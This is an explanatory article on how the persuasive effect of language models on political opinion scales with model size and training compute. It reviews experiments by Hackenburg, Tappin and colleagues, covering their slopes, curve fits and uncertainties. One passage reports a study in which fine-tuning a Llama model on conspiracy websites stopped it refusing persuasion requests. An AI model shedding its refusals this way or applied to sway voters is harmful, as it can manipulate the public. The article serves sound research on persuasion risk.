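# How persuasiveness scales with language model size and compute

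## How persuasive effect and model scale are measured

Large language models are computer programs with billions of numerical weights, which developers adjust until the program predicts human text well. These models can draft campaign leaflets or argue about politics in a chat, and in experiments people's stated opinions shift when they do. Researchers study whether larger models shift opinions further, and by how much.

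The idea that larger models should be more persuasive comes from earlier work on text prediction. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add weights, training text and computing power. The few organisations that can afford the largest models would have an advantage if persuasiveness also rose steeply with size, but someone with a small model on a laptop might persuade nearly as well if size added little.

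Most of the curves relating persuasion to model scale come from two large experiments. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had Americans read one short argument, usually written by one of 24 models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had people in Britain talk with a model about a political issue. Both papers plot the change in opinion on the vertical axis and model scale on the horizontal axis.

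### Persuasive effect

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to read an argument for lowering the voting age. The other half, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then rates their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100. The readers average 56 and the control group averages 50. The persuasive effect is the difference, 6 points.

A study needs a control group even if it questions readers both before and after they read the argument, because their answers can change for other reasons. Suppose both groups averaged 48 at the start. The readers then rose 8 points, but the control group rose 2 points without reading anything, perhaps because of the week's news or because people answer differently when asked a question a second time. Two of the readers' 8 points are therefore not due to the argument and should be subtracted. Random assignment makes the subtraction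 fair because it leaves the two groups alike on average in everything except the argument.

In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a 75% chance of reading a model's message, a 5% chance of reading a human's and a 20% chance of being assigned to the control group. They asked for opinions only afterwards, using four questions. In the conversation experiments, they asked for opinions before and after, but still computed the effect by comparing the groups' later answers. They used the earlier answers to make the estimate more precise.

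Dropout can bias the comparison if people the chatbot fails to persuade are more likely to quit. About 0.5% of participants left the single-message experiment after being assigned to a group, and between 1.7% and 3.5% left the conversation experiments, where dropout differed somewhat across groups. The team repeated its conversation analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

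An average effect of 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose 50 is the line between opposing and supporting the lower voting age. The average rises by 6 points in each of the following cases. If everyone moves from 40 to 46, nobody crosses the line. If everyone moves from 47 to 53, everybody does. If ten people in a hundred rise by 60 points and the rest stay put, only those ten cross. Points are easiest to mistake for votes in studies of elections. Scientific American reported on an experiment in which more than 2,000 US adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a model that argued for one of them. Preferences moved by a couple of points on average, which doesn't mean that a couple of votes in every hundred changed.

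A change in points also differs from a percentage change. If a persuasive effect rises from 6 points to 9, the gain is 3 points, or 50%, and headlines tend to use the larger number.

The ends of the rating scale limit how much opinion change an experiment can detect. Someone who starts at 97 out of 100 can move up by at most 3 points, however good the argument. Both teams therefore chose issues on which average opinion started out moderate, at least for the main scaling comparisons. This limit comes from the rating scale and is separate from any limit on persuasion itself.

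### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the weights that developers adjust in training. Models process text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. During pre-training, the long first phase of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and a procedure slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications.

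A short rule links the three quantities. To make a prediction, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, which makes four. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly put the cost at six operations per parameter per token, so that

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule leaves out the work that depends on how much text the model has in view at once, a relatively small share for the models they studied.

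Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7 billion parameters and saw 4 trillion tokens in pre-training:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.68 × 10^23 FLOP.

Meta's Llama3-405B has 405 billion parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The larger model has 58 times as many parameters as the smaller one and was trained on nearly four times as much text, so its training took about 217 times as much compute.

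Parameters and compute can rank models in opposite orders. Llama3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took more than twice as much compute to train as Qwen1.5-14B, with 14 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give a more extreme example, a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below that of Qwen1.5-7B, which has nearly twelve times as many parameters. It therefore matters that the single-message experiment plots its curve against parameters, while the conversation experiments use compute.

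Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the sensible parameter count for them includes only the active ones. The conversation study labels its axis "effective compute", a term other researchers often reserve for compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. The study's values for the Qwen and Llama models in the examples above come directly from the 6ND rule, without that adjustment.

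The developers of many of the best-known models have published neither N nor D, so outsiders cannot apply the rule and have to estimate where these models fall on the horizontal axis. For the single-message curve, Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for both OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, while noting unconfirmed reports of about 1.7 trillion. Larger assumed sizes gave similar results. For the conversation curve, they relied mainly on figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the organisation can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, or by working backwards from a model's scores on standard tests.

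The resulting uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's least certain grade of estimate, which covers GPT-4, allows an error of up to 31 times in either direction at 90% confidence. That range covers about three orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for all the open models in the conversation experiments, from the smallest to Llama3-405B.

### Post-training, and what people read or talked to

A model that has only been pre-trained can do little except continue text. Asked to write a persuasive message, it may add more instructions instead of writing the message. Post-training is the later training that makes a model follow instructions, hold a conversation or pursue a given aim. It can change how well a model persuades without changing its parameter count or pre-training compute, so two models of the same scale may differ in persuasiveness.

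Both teams took open models, whose parameters anyone may download, and did the post-training themselves so that it would not confound the comparison. In the single-message experiment, every open model got the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. In the conversation experiments, every open model the team tuned got the same 100,000 dialogues. Because these chat-tuned models had the same post-training within each experiment, differences in their persuasiveness are easier to attribute to scale. Developer post-trained models, such as GPT-4o as OpenAI offers it, went through procedures that outsiders cannot see and that differ from company to company. They show what the strongest available systems can do, but if a larger one persuades better, the cause may be its size or its post-training.

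Some experiments show participants a static message, a written argument of about 200 words that they cannot answer, while others use a conversation, in which participants can object and the model can reply. The British conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and the model was instructed to persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues assigned some participants to a static message from GPT-4o and others to a conversation with it, the conversation moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger, so their direct comparison carries more weight, though the two studies also differed in country and issues. The American single-message curve and the British conversation curve differ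 in country and issues too, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

### Reading a slope on a logarithmic axis

The models in these studies differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands. Researchers plot scale on a logarithmic axis because nearly all the models would be bunched together at the left edge of an ordinary one. Each equal step to the right on a logarithmic axis multiplies scale by the same factor, so the distance from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters equals the distance from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

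A straight line on such a graph has the equation

effect = a + b × ln(N),

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is the slope. The natural logarithm goes up by 1 whenever N grows by a factor of about 2.718, which is an awkward amount to picture. A tenfold increase raises it by 2.303. To turn a slope per natural-log unit into a slope per tenfold increase, one multiplies by 2.303; for the gain per doubling, by 0.693.

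The single-message study reports a slope of 1.26 points per natural-log unit of parameters, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and 0.9 for each doubling. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.5 to 4.3 points per tenfold increase.

The conversion matters because the conversation study already reports its slope, 1.59 points, per tenfold increase. The other study's converted slope is 2.9, which is larger than 1.59, although the unconverted figure of 1.26 is smaller. The two slopes still aren't directly comparable, because 2.9 is per tenfold increase in parameters and 1.59 is per tenfold increase in compute. If a model has ten times the parameters but is trained on the same text, compute grows tenfold and the slope stays at 2.9. If the amount of text also grows tenfold, compute grows a hundredfold, and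 the slope is about 1.45 per tenfold increase in compute. Without knowing how training text grew with model size, it is impossible to tell from the two published slopes whether scale matters more in conversation.

### Rising persuasion, diminishing returns and ceilings

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that larger models persuade more, that returns to scale diminish, and that persuasion is approaching a ceiling. Larger models can persuade more without diminishing returns, and returns can diminish without persuasion approaching a ceiling. The table shows two invented curves, both starting at 5 points for a 1-billion-parameter model.

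| Parameters | Log-linear curve, 2 points per tenfold increase | Log-logistic curve with an upper limit of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 billion | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 billion | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 1 trillion | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| 10 trillion | 13.0 | 9.9 |

Persuasion rises with scale on both curves, with diminishing returns. On the log-linear curve, the first 2-point gain takes 9 billion extra parameters, while the 2-point gain between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters takes 900 billion, so each extra parameter adds a hundredth as much. This curve has no ceiling, however, and every further tenfold increase in model size adds another 2 points. Only the log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped, levels off at a maximum that further scaling cannot exceed.

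*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), an early version of the single-message study, reported a "log scaling law" and "sharply diminishing returns" in the same sentence. The two claims are consistent because any log-linear curve has diminishing returns per added parameter. For the same reason, the phrase "sharply diminishing returns" is not in itself evidence of a ceiling. The published version does suggest that an effective ceiling may be near, based on a separate comparison of curve shapes.

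Persuasive effect must have a ceiling, because an average on a 0–100 scale cannot pass 100. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point about their own curves, which had to flatten eventually because prediction error cannot fall below zero. But from a control-group mean of 50, the log-linear curve in the table would reach 100 only after more than eighteen further tenfold increases beyond 10 trillion parameters, far beyond any conceivable training run. A ceiling that matters in practice would have to appear much earlier, as a shrinking gain from each successive tenfold increase. The two invented curves differ by at most 0.6 of a point up to 100 billion parameters, which would be hard to detect in a survey. They separate clearly only among the largest models, and outsiders have to guess the size of most of those.

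## Model size and the persuasiveness of single written messages

Log-linear and log-logistic curves look much the same until models become very large, so researchers need precise measurements of large models to tell them apart. The single-message experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is the main attempt to do this for written arguments. It gives good evidence that larger models write more persuasive messages. Its evidence that the gains are about to stop is weaker and depends heavily on two commercial models whose sizes the researchers had to assume.

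### The experiment

The team recruited 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant gave an opinion on a policy proposal chosen at random from a set of ten. The proposals included a work requirement for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), tighter border restrictions, voting rights for convicted felons and the abolition of the electoral college. Some appeal more to liberals and others to conservatives. They came from an earlier study led by Ben Tappin, a member of the team, which had found that short messages could shift opinion on them.

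Of the 24 models, 22 were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon). The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. A family is a set of models that one developer or research group releases in several sizes, usually with similar designs and training text, so comparing models within a family comes close to varying size alone.

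Before post-training the open models on the same 10,000 examples, the team ran a pilot with 2,325 people to see whether the choice of examples mattered. It tuned Llama-2-7B on three different public datasets and compared these versions with Meta's own tuned version. The four did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, which makes it less likely that the main results depend on the particular examples, although the pilot covered only one model size.

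Each model wrote three messages on each issue, each from a slightly different prompt asking for about 200 words. That made 30 messages per model and 720 in total. The human benchmark was ten messages, one per issue, which researchers had written for Tappin's earlier study and found to be persuasive. The team did not train any model to persuade and gave the models no information about their readers.

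The researchers also sorted the models into four groups by size and gave each group about a quarter of the readers. Fourteen models with up to 7 billion parameters shared one quarter, with about 350 readers each, while the two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, shared another, with about 2,400 each. This gave the most precise estimates for the largest models, where the possible curves diverge, but left the estimate for any single small model rather noisy.

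### How much size adds

Messages from a model of average size, which the authors put at 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). Larger models persuaded more, with the effect rising by 1.26 points per natural-log unit of size (interval 0.65 to 1.87), or about 2.9 points per tenfold increase. The slope's interval lies well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the trend.

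The study also compared every model directly with Claude 3 Opus, the more persuasive of the two commercial models. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, although it has over 40 times as many parameters if the assumed size of 300 billion is right. Llama-2-13B was also nearly as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

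These ties do not mean that size hardly matters. The fitted line itself implies that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by

1.26 × ln(300 / 7) ≈ 4.7 points,

which is not far short of the average effect of a message. Qwen1.5-7B may therefore be unusually persuasive for its size, or its estimate may be too high, which could easily happen with about 350 readers. It is also possible that the straight line overstates how much the largest models gain. The comparison shows that some small models can come close to the best commercial models of early 2024, but the typical small model did worse.

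Hackenburg and colleagues describe the commercial models as "only slightly more persuasive" than models at least ten times smaller. The 2.9-point difference is small on a 100-point scale, but it is half the average persuasive effect in the experiment.

### Variation across issues and messages

The slope varied widely between issues, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.87 around the mean of 1.26 (both in points per unit of the natural log of model size). If the slopes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of issues have a slope between 0.9 and 4.9 points per tenfold increase in size, and larger models would have no advantage on roughly one issue in fourteen. The standard deviation is uncertain, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.56, because the study had only ten issues.

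Issues also differed in how far people moved overall, with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. The estimated correlation between this movement and the effect of model size was 0.35, but its interval ran from −0.43 to 0.86, so it is unclear whether size helps more on issues where people are easier to persuade.

The effects of individual messages varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points after the researchers adjusted for issue, model and model size. That is more than the gain a tenfold increase in parameters would bring. Testing many messages on real readers and picking the best might therefore increase persuasion more than switching to a much larger model. However, some of this variation probably comes from very small models, which sometimes wrote garbled or irrelevant text. Once the researchers adjusted for such failures, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion.

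The variation between messages also limits how finely the experiment can compare two models. With 30 messages per model and a standard deviation of 3.42, a model's average has a standard error of at least

3.42 / √30 ≈ 0.62 points,

however many people read the messages. For the difference between two models, that gives a margin of about 1.7 points either way at 95% confidence. More readers would not shrink this margin, but more messages would.

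### Checks on the main result

The trend held when the team assumed that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had larger sizes, ranging to more than 1 trillion parameters, instead of 300 billion. A larger assumed size moves the two models to the right on the graph without changing how persuasive they were, so the curve looks flatter at the top.

The team added a separate term for each model family, because a family with larger models might also have had better training text. The association between size and persuasiveness remained. It also remained when the team left out Pythia-70M, the smallest model, whose messages readers were much more likely to identify as AI-written. The number of training tokens, another measure of scale, predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters.

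The participants were more liberal, more Democratic and more often female than the US population. The authors argue that this would most likely raise or lower all the effects together without changing the shape of the curve. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that underrepresented groups respond to model size in much the same way as the rest of the sample.

The team also added a squared term and then a cubed term to the log-linear model to let the line bend. Neither significantly improved the prediction. If persuasiveness were already nearing a ceiling, with returns falling off faster than the log-linear model allows, the squared term might have shown it. But with only 24 language models, many of them measured imprecisely, the test could easily have missed a gentle bend.

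### Comparing five curves

The argument for a ceiling is based on a separate analysis that the team had not planned in advance. They fitted five curves to the opinions of the roughly 19,500 people who had read a model's message. The first was the log-linear curve. The second was a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the outcome by the same factor, so growth never stops. The third and fourth were the log-logistic and logistic curves, which are both S-shaped with an upper limit. The fifth, the saturating-growth curve, also levels off but rises steeply from the start.

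The researchers compared the curves on three measures, all of which are better when lower. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) fall as a curve fits the data more closely and rise with each adjustable number in the curve. For the third, cross-validation, they left out one language model at a time, fitted the curve to the other 23 and measured the error in its prediction for the missing one.

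| Curve | Levels off? | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Yes | 187,905.6 | 187,937.1 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Yes | 187,908.5 | 187,940.0 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | No | 187,915.1 | 187,938.7 | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 187,917.0 | 187,940.6 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 188,001.1 | 188,024.7 | 3.17 |

The saturating-growth curve fits far worse than the others, and the remaining four are close together.

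The log-logistic curve has the best AIC and BIC, but its lead over the log-linear curve is 9.4 on AIC and only 1.5 on BIC. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of Δ corresponds to relative support of e^(Δ/2), which is about 110 to 1 on AIC and about 2 to 1 on BIC. The leads differ because the log-logistic curve has one more parameter, for which AIC adds a penalty of 2 and BIC adds a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of the sample size, here about 9.9. In cross-validation, the log-logistic curve's error was about 5% lower than the log-linear curve's.

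Even the AIC gap probably overstates the evidence. The curve comparison treats about 19,500 people as independent observations, but they read only 720 messages from 24 models, and people who read the same message were responding to the same strengths and faults. The main analysis did allow for this grouping.

An S-shaped curve is flat at the bottom as well as the top, so it may also fit better partly because the smallest models barely persuade anyone. A better fit for that reason would not be evidence of a ceiling, or of how persuasive models above 300 billion parameters are. The saturating-growth curve also has an upper limit but fits poorly, which suggests that the shape at the lower end matters a good deal.

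The evidence for flattening would be stronger if the commercial models were larger than the team assumed. When the researchers set their size at 1.7 trillion parameters, the S-shaped curves' AIC advantage over the alternatives grew to between 15 and 25. BIC penalizes complexity more heavily, but the advantage over the log-linear curve would still be roughly 7 to 17. However, the study counts only active parameters, so 1.7 trillion would be too high if it includes inactive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

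On balance, the data favor a curve that flattens, but not strongly enough to rule out continued slow growth. Someone who already expected log-linear growth would have little reason to change their mind.

### What the curves imply for larger models

The choice of curve matters most beyond the range of the data. On the log-linear curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain 1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.26 × ln(100) ≈ 5.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues made the same extrapolation with the log-logistic curve and found much smaller gains.

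| Increase from 300 billion parameters | Log-linear slope | Log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times, to 3 trillion | +2.9 points | Under +1 point |
| 100 times, to 30 trillion | +5.8 points | +1.25 points |

With only the slope's uncertainty included, the log-linear figures range from 1.5 to 4.3 points for the first step and from 3.0 to 8.6 points for both steps together.

The two columns come from different estimators, so the comparison is only illustrative. The log-linear slope comes from the main analysis, which first estimated the effect of each message and then related those effects to model size. The log-logistic curve comes from the later analysis of individual opinions, in which half of the readers saw messages from the four largest models, so those models strongly influenced the fit.

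The authors calculate that the power law would imply gains of perhaps as much as 5 points, which is less than the 5.8 from the main analysis. A power law bends upwards on a logarithmic axis, so it should outgrow a log-linear curve fitted to the same data in the same way. A log-linear curve fitted to the individual opinions would therefore probably give a smaller gain than the table shows, and would differ less from the log-logistic curve.

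The paper puts the ceiling at about 12 points, averaged across issues, but notes that it could be higher for models trained specifically to persuade. The ceiling therefore limits only what size alone can achieve, for one short message from a model with ordinary post-training.

A direct test would need a much larger model of known size. At 3 trillion parameters, the two columns differ by about 2 points, only slightly more than the 1.7-point margin from using 30 messages per model. With 120 messages per model, that margin would fall to about 0.9 points.

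### From the preprint to the published paper

The June 2024 preprint had "log scaling law" in its title but also referred to an "imminent ceiling", which a log-linear curve does not have. The version published in March 2025 reported the same experiment, but the team had dropped that phrase from the title and added the comparison of curves.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made the abstract's wording more cautious between the preprint and the published version. They first described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than much smaller ones, then changed "barely" to "only slightly". They changed their prediction that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages to say that it "may not". They also replaced their claim of an imminent ceiling with the "possibility" of an effective one.

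Publicity for the paper left out some of this caution. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger worked, announced that "we may be hitting the ceiling" and referred to "today's 300-billion-parameter giants". In the paper, 300 billion parameters was an assumed lower bound.

### Evidence from newer models

Every model in the experiment dates from 2024 or earlier. The forecast covers only models built with techniques that existed at the time, so it does not account for later changes in how developers build them. No study seems to have directly replicated the size curve with newer models, and the closest later studies do not settle whether it still holds.

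Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments included static messages from two newer OpenAI models. They report an effect of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5, which had roughly five and a half times the training compute by the estimates they used. The comparison is shaky because the two figures come from separate experiments and the first may be wrong. They also describe a 2.94-point advantage for conversation with GPT-4o as 41%, which implies a static effect of about 7.2 points. If so, the larger model did slightly worse. The difference is small either way, and is compatible with both slow growth and a ceiling.

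Pooling older studies reveals little about the effect of model size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. But it had only five results for GPT-3, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude 3, too few to detect modest differences, and the studies varied in topic and type of message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT was more persuasive than its predecessor GPT-3 at writing political messages for particular kinds of reader. ChatGPT also had more advanced training, so its advantage can't be attributed to size.

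Training can make a small model more persuasive without making it larger. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, some written by GPT-4 and others by versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the Llama model on conspiracy websites stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments then increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. GPT-4's texts moved opinion no more than a neutral text did.

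The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive. The newer study does not overturn that finding, because it had only about 167 people per group and its texts were personalised. It also varied the Llama model's training rather than its size, so it can't show whether persuasiveness levels off as models get larger.

Other recent experiments, which tested conversations rather than single messages, suggest that newer commercial models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did, whereas earlier research found that older models were about as persuasive as the advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were also more persuasive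 than professional canvassers and championship debaters. A model in a conversation can answer objections and supply new facts, so these results may be weak evidence of what a larger model could do with a single 200-word message.

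## Training compute and the persuasiveness of conversations

Scale might help a model more in conversation, where it has to respond to a person's objections, than in a single written message. The best test so far is a set of British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Persuasive effect rose by 1.6 to 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This is clear evidence that scale matters, but little reason to think it matters more in conversation than in writing.

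### Three experiments and 17 models

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues count 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 distinct accounts. Each participant first explained their view of an issue in writing, then exchanged 2 to 10 turns with a model. They could stop after the second turn and still receive their fee. For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions, such as to present facts, tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. A model's measured effect is therefore an average over good and bad strategies.

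The first experiment compared 13 models on ten issues taken from YouGov polls. The second mainly tested extra training for persuasion, and the third tested recent models from OpenAI and xAI; both used a broader set of 697 issues. The scaling analysis excluded every model that had received extra training for persuasion, which left ten chat-tuned models and seven that their developers had post-trained. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3-beta, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, about 64,000 times as much.

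The team estimated each model's effect against the control group in the same experiment, then fitted a line through all the estimates, allowing each experiment its own starting level. The separate starting levels matter because the experiments used different issues. The team tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in all three experiments, and its effect stayed between 8.4 and 8.6 points, so the starting levels seem to have been similar.

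### The pooled slope and the chat-tuned slope

Across all 17 models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the chat-tuned models alone, it rose by 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25).

The second figure is the cleaner estimate of compute's effect, because all the chat-tuned models had the same post-training. Most of the developer post-trained models are at the top of the compute range, so a line fitted to all 17 models mixes the effect of compute with that of the developers' post-training. Among the developer post-trained models alone, there is no reliable relationship between compute and persuasiveness.

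The team committed to the pooled analysis before collecting the data and added the separate chat-tuned analysis later, which is a point in favor of the pooled slope. But the reason for preferring the chat-tuned slope doesn't depend on the results, and the two figures are close anyway.

These are the chat-tuned models in the first experiment:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10^21 FLOP) | Persuasive effect (95% interval) |
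|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 7.2 | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 2.4 trillion | 26 | 1.7 (0.5 to 2.8) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 2.4 trillion | 58 | 3.1 (1.9 to 4.3) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 168 | 5.4 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4 trillion | 336 | 4.9 (3.9 to 5.9) |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 720 | 5.2 (4.2 to 6.3) |
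| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 768 | 7.4 (6.3 to 8.4) |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1,296 | 6.3 (5.1 to 7.4) |
| Llama3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6,300 | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) |
| Llama3-405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 36,450 | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.3) |

The three smallest models fall below the fitted line, the largest falls almost exactly on it, and the rest scatter around it or somewhat above. Points from a flattening curve would look roughly like this around a straight line. To check for flattening, the researchers compared the line with a flexible curve on how well each predicted estimates left out of the fit. The curve scored better by 2.5 (standard error 1.3) among chat-tuned models, while the line scored better by 0.5 (standard error 2.5) across all 17 models. Both differences are smaller than two standard errors, so the researchers kept the straight line in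 both cases.

Persuasiveness may grow more slowly with compute among the largest chat-tuned models, but these data are too imprecise to show this clearly. From Llama3-70B to Llama3-405B, compute grew nearly sixfold and the effect grew by 0.75 points, or about 1 point per tenfold increase in compute. The margin of error on that 0.75-point difference is about ±1.3 points, so the true slope could be zero or well above 1.83.

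### What ten or a hundred times more compute would add

Hackenburg and colleagues extend the pooled line beyond the data. They predict that a model trained with ten times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would be 1.59 points more persuasive than those models, and one trained with a hundred times the compute would be 3.19 points more persuasive. They use a baseline of 10.6 points for the leading models, so the predicted effects are about 12.2 and 13.8 points.

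The interval around the slope implies gains of 1.1 to 2.1 points for the first step and 2.1 to 4.3 for both steps together. The slope for chat-tuned models would give 1.8 and 3.7 points. All these figures assume that the line stays straight. If the possible bend among the chat-tuned models is real, the figures would be too high, and the ranges don't account for that.

The slopes and predicted gains are the same as in the July 2025 preprint, but the difference between the slopes of the two groups of models changed slightly, from 1.41 to 1.39 points. The presentation changed more noticeably. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues introduced its main finding with the words "Contrary to popular concerns", which the later version omits. The later version also adds the 10.6-point baseline, which readers need to judge whether a gain of 1.59 points is large or small.

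### Conversation compared with a static message

Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points, or 41%, further than a static message from the same model (interval 1.45 to 4.43 points). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52% (interval 2.55 to 4.65 points). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages".

The comparison shows that conversation persuades more at a given scale. Whether it also gains more from scale depends on how its advantage changes as models grow. Suppose a large model moves opinion by 6 points with a message and 9 with a conversation, and a small model's message moves it by 3. If conversation adds 3 points at every size, the small model's conversation moves opinion by 6 points, and scale adds 3 points in both formats. If conversation instead adds 50% at every size, the small model's conversation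 moves opinion by 4.5 points, and scale adds 4.5 points for conversations but only 3 for messages. The large model's results are the same in both cases.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the only models the team tested in both conversations and static messages. Conversation's lead over static messages was 0.66 points wider for GPT-4.5, the model with more training compute, but the margin of error on that increase is about 1.8 points. The two models also differ in post-training, and the comparisons come from experiments with different issues. Even the rise in the relative lead from 41% to 52% is doubtful, because the reported static effect of 6.1 points for GPT-4o would make the 41% figure 48%. A proper test would have a small and a large chat-tuned model each write messages and hold conversations on the same issues.

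The advantage of conversation over reading a message also seems to fade. When the team questioned participants again a month later, the effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading its message from 6.1 to 3.0. The decline in conversation's advantage was statistically significant, although the interval is wide (0.5 to 5.2 points). This follow-up analysis covered only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the advantage of larger models over smaller ones fades too.

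### Comparing the slopes of the two studies

Comparing the published slopes is another way to test whether scale matters more in conversation. The single-message slope is about 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. This equals 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute if training text grows in proportion to model size, or 2.9 points if the amount of text stays fixed. The conversation slopes of 1.59 and 1.83 points lie between these two values.

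More generally, suppose that the number of training tokens grows in proportion to N^k, where N is the number of parameters. Compute then grows in proportion to N^(1 + k), and

slope per tenfold compute = slope per tenfold parameters / (1 + k).

Here k is 1 if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 0 if a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text.

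In the British experiment, the amount of training text varied little within each model family. All three Llama 3 models in the table were trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the Qwen1.5 models on between 2.4 and 4 trillion. Across the ten chat-tuned models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with only about an 18-fold increase in compute, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.25.

It is therefore better to put the conversation results on the parameter scale directly, using the published effect for each model. As a check on the method, a line fitted to the chat-tuned estimates, weighted by precision, rises by about 1.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the published 1.83. Fitted against parameters instead, the line rises by about 2.3 points per tenfold increase. This figure is approximate, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't report it. Weighting every model in the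 first experiment equally gives about 2.8.

The slope in conversation is between 2.3 and 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 2.9 for single messages. Both conversation figures are well within the interval for single messages, which is 1.5 to 4.3. There may be a real difference in either direction, but these results don't show that conversation benefits more from scale.

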